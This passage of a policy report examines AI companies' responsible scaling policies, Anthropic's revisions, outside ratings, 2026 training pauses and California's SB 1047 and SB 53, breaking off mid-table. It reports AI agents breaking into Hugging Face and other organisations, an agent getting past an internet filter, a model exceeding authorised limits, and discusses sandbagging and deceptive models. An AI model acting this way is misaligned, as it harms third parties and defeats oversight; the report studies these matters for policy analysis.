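A policy's protection becomes weaker near a threshold. One defender thought that companies could make the chance of missing a danger as small as they liked by using more sensitive tests, and called this an engineering problem. His opponent imagined Anthropic's researchers estimating a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase in scale would produce an ASL-3 model, and asked whether that was low enough to go ahead. A policy that states no limit gives no way to decide. Another commenter, on the LessWrong post *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, asked whether people expected the tests never to miss a dangerous capability, and whether anyone would know when the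 tests had started to miss them.

### What changed inside Anthropic

By 2026, the forecasts could be compared with some experience. When Anthropic published the third version of its policy that February, Karnofsky wrote a long account of what the earlier versions had done. He was an insider with a financial interest in the company, and he was defending his own rewrite. But he also described several failures, which makes his account more useful than a simple defence.

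Karnofsky's best example of success is resistance to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. He believed that Anthropic's models were harder to jailbreak for certain uses, mainly help with chemical and biological weapons, than they would have been without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters that check for dangerous exchanges, largely because the policy required strong resistance to jailbreaks.

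Anthropic needed people to build the filters, and other teams to fit them into its products, run them cheaply, handle complaints when they blocked harmless requests, and decide which customers to exempt. Companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Karnofsky thought that without a shared public goal, only some teams would have treated this work as important, and the protection would have been weak. Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Staff who later wanted to loosen a filter knew they would have to justify the change in the report's next update.

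This is plausible evidence that a policy can change what a company does, but weaker evidence that it reduces existential risk. Karnofsky ranked the danger of amateurs using AI to make such weapons below the most extreme risks, and he was unsure whether the protection had been worth the effort.

The results on security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to put more people and effort into security, especially into limiting how fast data can leave its systems. These limits make it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky considered them a reasonable bet, but worried that work on them had drawn attention away from many small, dull improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks.

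Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required protection against theft by technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky thought that protection was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the easier interpretation even without the data limits. If so, the data limits, which were the policy's most visible security project, were not needed to meet the standard.

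In May 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noticed the same ambiguity. He pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a series of short posts, that Anthropic had loosened the standard about a week before announcing its ASL-3 protections. The company no longer had to withstand theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt doubted this, because outsiders didn't know how many employees could get such access or exactly which systems the phrase covered. He welcomed the new protections but objected to weakening the standard at the last minute. His post suggests that the policy produced real security work, but that Anthropic met its deadline partly by changing the requirement.

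### What outside ratings add

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not matching commitments a competitor had already made.

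The results show that Campos's complaints still applied two years later. No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both severity and probability. Almost none described how it would look for kinds of risk it had not already listed. None set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Safeguards were weakest against loss of control, where AI systems escape human direction. For this risk, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

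Campos co-wrote the report and helped write the framework its criteria come from, so this is not an independent test of his views. Stelling and colleagues did publish the reasoning and quotations behind each score, so readers can check the scores. They graded written commitments, so a company would score badly if it had good practices but a thin policy, and well if it had an impressive policy that it ignored. They graded the version of Anthropic's policy that was in force before the 2026 rewrite.

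The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the documents. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to early June 2026, including test reports, published research and answers to a questionnaire. The institute campaigned for a pause in 2023, but the grades are the reviewers' own. The table gives both sets of results for the five companies that have published frameworks and appear in both ratings.

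| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Existential safety grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- | F |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | D |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The ratings agree on the top two and differ slightly on Meta and Google DeepMind. Every company did worse on existential safety than on its framework (the last two columns), which matters more to someone worried about extinction. Reviewers considered work such as Anthropic's classifiers constructive, but judged the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". A company can evidently write a better policy without having a credible plan for controlling very powerful AI.

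Neither rating measures how much risk a policy removes. Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it has eliminated 34% of the danger, and a company could double its score by documenting what it already does. The ratings are more useful for finding claims of low risk that aren't supported by evidence an outsider could check.

### How far tests can still support a claim of low risk

For a model well below every threshold, the argument from 2023 still works, provided that the testers have tried hard to bring out its abilities. The most capable models are no longer in that position. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping people develop weapons was low. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in 2026 and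 wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. A company with such a model can't argue that the model is harmless, so it has to argue that its safeguards will hold.

Events after May 2025 also count against part of Christiano's reasoning. He expected that safeguards would either be adequate or become more clearly inadequate. Karnofsky reported that more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He called this a "grey zone", in which a company can't show that a model is safe or persuade others that it is dangerous, and he expected it to last a long time. The warning came before any catastrophe, as Christiano had predicted, but it was too unclear for anyone to judge whether to stop.

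Trials that measure how much a model helps real people are among the better ways to narrow that uncertainty. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run one on the flagship models they assessed. These trials are slow and companies now replace models quickly, so the results may describe a model that few people still use. Timing weakens other tests too. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, too late to prevent any harm from that use.

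If a model can recognise a test, a low score doesn't show that a dangerous ability is missing. Stelling and colleagues note that an AI system might hide such an ability during evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model to do its best on the task makes hiding harder, but testers still need a way to tell whether the fine-tuning worked. Tests of safeguards are less vulnerable to this problem when the safeguard is a separate filter, because experts can attack the filter directly whatever the model does. Tests of a model's aims are the most vulnerable, because a deceptive model would also behave well under observation.

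The people interpreting the results may also have reasons to prefer a low score. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below those thresholds or that safeguards were on track, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. Removing the automatic pause eases that pressure but also reduces the effect of an alarming result.

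Outside review could reduce the dependence on a company's own judgement, but little had taken place by early 2026. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had almost no experience with outside review of its risk assessments, beyond a partial pilot on one of the four kinds of threat it tracked. The company was aiming for regular reviews as soon as possible, but had committed to them only for models with very high capabilities.

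## Checking whether company promises hold under competition

Anthropic's pause commitment lasted 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026. Christiano's estimate of what a policy could achieve assumed that developers would either manage a danger or stop, so it depends heavily on whether a company will keep a promise to stop when its competitors don't. Anthropic's policy is the easiest to track because the company published each version and explained most of the changes.

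### How the exception grew

Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy committed the company, in bold on the second page, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen these rules in "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help to prevent it. Competition from a company with weaker safeguards fell far short of that standard. Even in an emergency, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

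The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect in October 2024. Anthropic still called it a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards, but a footnote now contained a much broader escape clause. Williams and Freund quote the clause as covering the possibility that another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

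The 2023 exception was for using AI to stop a catastrophe, whereas the 2024 clause let Anthropic add to a danger because someone else was already creating it. That was hard to reconcile with the company's earlier decision to leave rivals' models out of its thresholds so that it could not use them to excuse its own.

Anthropic also reviewed its compliance in the policy's first year and admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, omitting some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and changing its autonomy tests without the policy update that the rules arguably required. In one subject, it had not designed the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level, because its methods could not predict that margin with confidence. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal, which is plausible for the models of 2024. Its remedies included changing the rules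 as well as following them better. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, the change Greenblatt objected to.

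By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the lower of the two research thresholds, which a model would cross if it could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing aims of their own. Two weeks after the report, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which kept only the higher threshold.

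The near miss did not start the rewrite, although the timing looks bad. Karnofsky had been pushing for it since February 2025. His reasons do support a milder version of the suspicion, which is that Anthropic dropped the promise when it expected that keeping it would soon be a heavy burden. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the highest thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards by then without a pause that might last for years.

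### What replaced the promise

In version 3.0 of its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping its existing ASL-3 protections. The old policy would have required Anthropic, at higher capability levels, to have security strong enough to stop theft by a hostile state. That is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. In 2023, a commenter on Hubinger's post suggested that companies publish two policies like these, to show what each would accept without its competitors' agreement. Anthropic accepted roughly the safeguards it had already built, plus a good deal of reporting.

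Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) keeps this structure. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each company would be better off if all were careful but loses by being careful alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

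Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap now lists goals for security, alignment and misuse prevention. One is to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but that it will openly grade its progress. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

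One conditional commitment to pause remains in an appendix. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate its researchers' work, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so clear evidence about competitors' progress will be hard to get.

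Anthropic has revised the third version several times. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, as any company is. Later that month it gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The policy also now uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, where it previously started at thousands of deaths. The new definition is closer to the risk this report is mainly about, but it requires less of the company.

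METR had expected companies to want an exception for competition, and in 2023 it proposed demanding conditions for using one. The table compares those conditions with what Anthropic adopted.

| | When the company may proceed without the full safeguards | What it must do first | What it must say |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Other developers' scaling poses an unacceptable risk | Exhaust other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation | Tell staff, the board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe |
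| Anthropic, version 1.0 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Consult governments | Make its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | A competitor passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | No prior step | Acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and make the case for US regulation |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 onwards | At any time, unless it has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Get board and trust approval if the comparison with competitors plays a major role | Publish its view of the risk, the comparison, and what it did to encourage regulation |

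Under METR's proposal, a company would have to advocate for changing the situation before using it as an excuse to invoke the exception. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to do the advocacy afterwards. In version 3.0, it promises to describe whatever advocacy it has done, and a short list would technically be enough. Version 3.0 is closer to METR's proposal on candour, because Anthropic says it will admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are no safer.

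### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky mainly argues that a pause by one company would not make the world safer under present conditions. He thinks some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and recruit. If a company three months ahead of its closest competitor stopped for a year, the world's most capable model would arrive at most three months later than otherwise, and the competitor would lead for the other nine months. The pause that remains in Anthropic's appendix follows this logic, since it applies only while Anthropic is ahead.

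The calculation leaves out any harm the company's own model would have done, for instance after a theft of its weights. A pause prevents that harm even if a rival continues. The calculation also assumes that competitors would move at the same speed whatever the leader did. But competitors that are partly copying the leader's methods, or raising money by promising to catch up with it, might slow down if it paused.

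Karnofsky doubts that a pause would help by alarming people. In the grey zone described earlier, a company that paused when it first became worried could not yet prove the danger, so it would look deluded. He also argues that a company leading the race is more credible when it proposes a halt than one that has already dropped out. He thinks a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but he has little confidence that anyone could specify them in advance.

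Williams and Freund see more value in the signal a pause would have sent. They think it would have shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have prompted others to act together. They don't think a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model would have the same effect. Neither side has much evidence, since no leading company had tried such a pause when they wrote.

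Karnofsky's other main argument is that the threat of an automatic pause put pressure on Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Dropping the threat won't remove every reason to understate a danger, because a finding of high risk would still worry customers and attract regulators.

He also thinks the old policy worked because of pressure to meet public goals, not because of the threatened pause. In his account, people built the jailbreak protections because everyone knew the company had publicly set that goal and managers would be annoyed if it failed. A Roadmap can supply the same pressure, and he expects realistic goals to motivate staff better than impossible ones. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. We can't learn much from either, because starting a research project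 is far easier than achieving the security it is meant to produce.

Karnofsky preferred a reasoned revision to a last-minute one. He thought that if Anthropic had kept the promise and then used its escape clause, other developers would have learned that such commitments disappear once they become inconvenient and that nobody reacts. But they could learn much the same thing from the revision.

### What people thought they had been promised

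The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that Anthropic should announce the change if it was not going to keep the promise. But he thought the company had broken its word to people who had relied on it, and had made later agreements between companies and with governments harder. He accepted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. However, the 2024 clause allowed lower safeguards when a competitor crossed the thresholds first, and Anthropic was now willing to cross them before anyone else.

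How much Anthropic promised depends partly on what its staff said. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reported that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He also pointed to an exchange in which Hubinger rebuked a critic for saying the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. He added that people should now have less faith in RSPs as a route to safety, because his argument had always depended on regulation following.

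The most useful testimony comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked whether Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of its commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas conceded that the text of the first policy, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but disputed the charge about voluntary measures, saying the aim had been to get such commitments into law by showing that they worked.

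That charge matters most to someone deciding whether to back a weaker proposal. Suppose an advocate in 2023 thought the pause commitment had a 50% chance of holding, and accepted a weaker law partly for that reason. If the real chance was 5%, the advocate got much less in return for that concession than they expected. They could have avoided the mistake, because the text allowed the company to revise the commitment from the start. It is safer to assume that a company will do what it would probably have done without a voluntary promise, with some allowance for the embarrassment of breaking it.

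Karnofsky regretted that people had come to see the policy as a binding promise, and wanted them to judge each revision on its merits. Mowshowitz replied that public anger was the enforcement mechanism. A voluntary promise restrains a company only if breaking it brings a penalty, and critics who forgive every well-argued revision remove that penalty. Anthropic could still be right to drop a bad rule. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it, but he wanted Anthropic to bear the consequences of having published it.

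Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, said he had never had any confidence in the policy and asked others to notice that he had been right to call it empty. As far as he could recall, AI companies had gone back on every promise to do something safe and expensive later, with one partial exception at DeepMind. He has a good case on the pause. Habryka had set up a prediction market on Hubinger's view that Anthropic's commitments might well force it to pause, and the market had fallen to about zero by the time Anthropic rewrote the policy. But calling the whole policy empty goes too far, because it also led Anthropic to build jailbreak protections that cost money and annoyed customers. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that Anthropic kept its promises when doing so was not too expensive.

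Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and eventually use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the third. They valued the Risk Reports especially for covering internal models, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. They also welcomed its promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards at a similar cost.

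They had substantial reservations. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress, decides what to redact, and must get outside review only in narrow circumstances. Other companies might copy the retreat without the added reporting. Anthropic could also have made more promises that didn't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

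Williams and Freund also argued that if competition prevents companies from being careful alone, as Anthropic says, then only rules for everyone will solve the problem, and Anthropic should be campaigning hard for them. In March 2026 they thought its efforts lagged behind what its own argument required, though they recognised that the political climate was difficult. Advocates can fairly apply the same test to any company that says competition prevents it from doing more. If it is sincere, it should support laws that would bind both it and its competitors, including laws stricter than its current practice.

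### Other companies' clauses and records

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made its promises depend on what its rivals do. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition is stricter than anything in Anthropic's 2024 clause, though OpenAI could satisfy it with safeguards only slightly better than a reckless competitor's.

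The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* said the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, a year before Anthropic did the same.

When several companies have such clauses, the least careful one can release all the others. Suppose a company has five serious competitors and each has a 90% chance of keeping equivalent safeguards, independently of the rest. The chance that all five do is 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one triggers the company's exception. The real figures are unknown, and competitors influence one another, but each new competitor makes a conditional promise weaker. A law that binds companies to their published frameworks does not solve this problem if the framework contains the exception, or if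 the company can publish a new one.

The record on earlier voluntary commitments is uneven. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made promises to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and sharing information. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Those eleven had published no evidence, though some may have had good security they didn't describe. But if outsiders can't check a promise, an advocate has little basis for deciding whether to rely on it.

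Anthropic's record of following its own policy is similarly mixed. It had promised to define ASL-4 capabilities and tests before training an ASL-3 model. It set higher capability thresholds in March 2025, two months before it activated its ASL-3 protections. But according to Williams and Freund, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards, and version 3.0 of the policy stopped referring to them.

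### The pauses of 2026

The companies stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, which is evidence against the view that they would never do so.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in OpenAI's framework, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. For two weeks, it also paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest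 planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

A written threshold and an incident both seem to have contributed to OpenAI's precautions. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so the limits on internal work are close to what an RSP is supposed to produce. The two-week training pause, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), followed the break-in. OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later, with its most powerful cyber abilities restricted. Reaching the threshold changed the safeguards and limited access but did not prevent the model's release.

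The second pause had a clearer cause. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that OpenAI stopped that run. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, linked the pause to earlier incidents involving US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to its agents' behavior. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

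OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Supporters of RSPs had hoped that test results would stop releases in this way. But the reported reason was unreliable behaviour, not a capability threshold that OpenAI had promised to act on.

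Anthropic's pause also came after incidents. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). A month later, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its RSP had no cyber threshold that could have caused the pause. Williams and Freund had noticed that version 3.0 removed the policy's references to cyber operations, and none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July version concerns cyberattacks.

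The effect of outside pressure is harder to separate from that of the incidents. Axios (September 2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, reported that the US Federal Trade Commission began investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. A Senate inquiry into the attack opened in early September, after the first OpenAI pause. Investigators may have made both companies more cautious, but the order of events suggests the incidents were the immediate cause.

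Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. The pauses don't clearly prove him wrong, since most followed incidents, and those that had ended by early October 2026 lasted only weeks. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. A few weeks without some training environments probably doesn't meet that condition.

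Incidents are a less ambiguous reason to stop than capability tests, because once agents have broken into a company, nobody has to infer the danger from a disputed test score. Advocates could ask companies to list in their policies the kinds of incident that will halt training and who outside the company must agree before it resumes. Such a rule would help least with a danger whose first clear sign is a catastrophe, since the company would have to stop while everything still seemed to be going well. OpenAI has come closest to doing that under a threshold written in advance, when it limited internal Astra work in August.

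## Comparing the strong bill that failed with the weaker state laws that passed

California came close to testing a stronger proposal against a weaker one. State senator Scott Wiener wrote two Senate bills on the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter one, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, and signed the weaker one, SB 53, exactly a year later. The author, the governor and the subject were the same, so most of the difference in outcome should come from what the bills required and what happened between the two decisions.

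### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and whose training computation cost more than $100 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. These harms also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

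Before training a model, a developer would have had to put in place protections against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy it controlled. It would also have needed a written safety and security protocol, very close to an RSP, describing the tests, the safeguards, the conditions for a full shutdown and the procedure for changing the protocol itself. The protocol's requirements had to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them, as METR had wanted in 2023. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol as written.

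Developers would also have had a general duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In judging whether a developer had met this duty, a court could have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how the developer compared with others that made similarly powerful models. Because of that comparison, one company's voluntary improvement could have put pressure on the rest. If Anthropic had adopted a better safeguard, a competitor without it would have found it harder to claim that it had taken reasonable care. But a court might also have excused a weak protocol because other developers' protocols were equally weak.

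SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. They also could not have used the model, even internally, for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. The bill did not expressly forbid further training, so even it required less than Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment.

From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have signed an annual statement that addressed the risk that following the protocol might not be enough. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used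 to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a company to stop what it was doing.

### What the August amendments bought

The final text of the failed bill was already a compromise. A version from earlier in 2024 would have set up a state office for frontier models to oversee developers' risk assessments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That version would also have held developers to a higher standard, "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe.

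On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support the bill, and listed the changes that would win its support. It wanted the state to require a protocol but leave the contents to each company. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or implement its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe occurred, the quality of the protocol would help decide whether the company was liable. Anthropic also asked the legislature to drop the planned state office and the identity checks on large cloud-computing customers, take contractors out of the whistleblower rules, and allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

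Anthropic's experience with its own RSP strengthened the case for requiring companies to have a policy but weakened the case for prescribing its contents. The company had applied its RSP to two product launches and found it a reasonable burden for a company that could afford to train such models, which is the kind of evidence Christiano had hoped RSPs would provide. But Anthropic's leaders had spent months on the policy, and the first launch still exposed many ambiguities, so the company argued that it was too early for the state to set fixed standards.

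Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. He removed the planned office and the penalty for perjury, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported, and the final text requires reasonable care instead of reasonable assurance. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), he said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes them more broadly to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill.

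On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the governor that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but was not certain. It still disliked the identity checks, the 72-hour deadline and the breadth of the whistleblower rules. It also worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

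Other opponents still opposed the bill. In a letter of 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged its added flexibility but found substantial remaining problems. Three days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and urged a veto. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

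Wiener therefore made large concessions and got only a lukewarm letter in return. Anthropic had committed to supporting the bill only if the legislature adopted all of its amendments. It had warned that it might not if the legislature adopted only some, so it could accept half the changes and still withhold a full endorsement. The amendments may also have helped the bill pass the Assembly, 48 to 16, but it's hard to tell because the Assembly never voted on the original version.

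### The veto and its reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said that a California-only law might well be justified. But he objected to the bill's method. Because SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, he thought it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller, specialised ones. It would also impose strict standards on a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

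The objection about size is hard to reconcile with Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53. That law also selects models by the computing power used to train them, without considering the setting in which people use them, and it adds a test of the developer's revenue. After the veto, Newsom had convened a group of experts on frontier AI, who cautioned against selecting developers by their size. Business groups quoted that advice against SB 53, but he signed it anyway. His signature supports Zvi Mowshowitz, who at the time of the veto, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe that Newsom really found SB 1047 insufficiently comprehensive.

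The request for empirical analysis fits the timing better, because the experts reported in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. But the most obvious difference between the bills is how much they demanded of companies. Mowshowitz also noted that Newsom had faced heavy lobbying, which is consistent with those demands explaining the different outcomes but doesn't show how much the lobbying mattered.

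SB 1047 passed with nearly enough votes to override the governor's veto. An override in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. The bill had received 48 votes in the Assembly, six too few, and 30 in the Senate, three more than needed. Some of those legislators would probably not have voted to override a governor of their own party, but a majority of both houses had voted for annual audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

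### What SB 53 kept

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

The main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company:

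- sets and tests capability thresholds
- applies safeguards and decides whether they are adequate before release or extensive internal use
- uses outside assessors
- protects the weights of unreleased models
- responds to serious incidents
- manages the risks of using its models internally.

The law doesn't set a standard for any of these, so a company could comply by clearly describing a poor approach. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

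The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of how far outsiders took part in them, when it releases a model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who work on such risks are legally protected if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the company's own framework. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company with these duties.

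The table compares the two bills with the policy that Anthropic published in 2023.

| | Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must publish a policy | Voluntary | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
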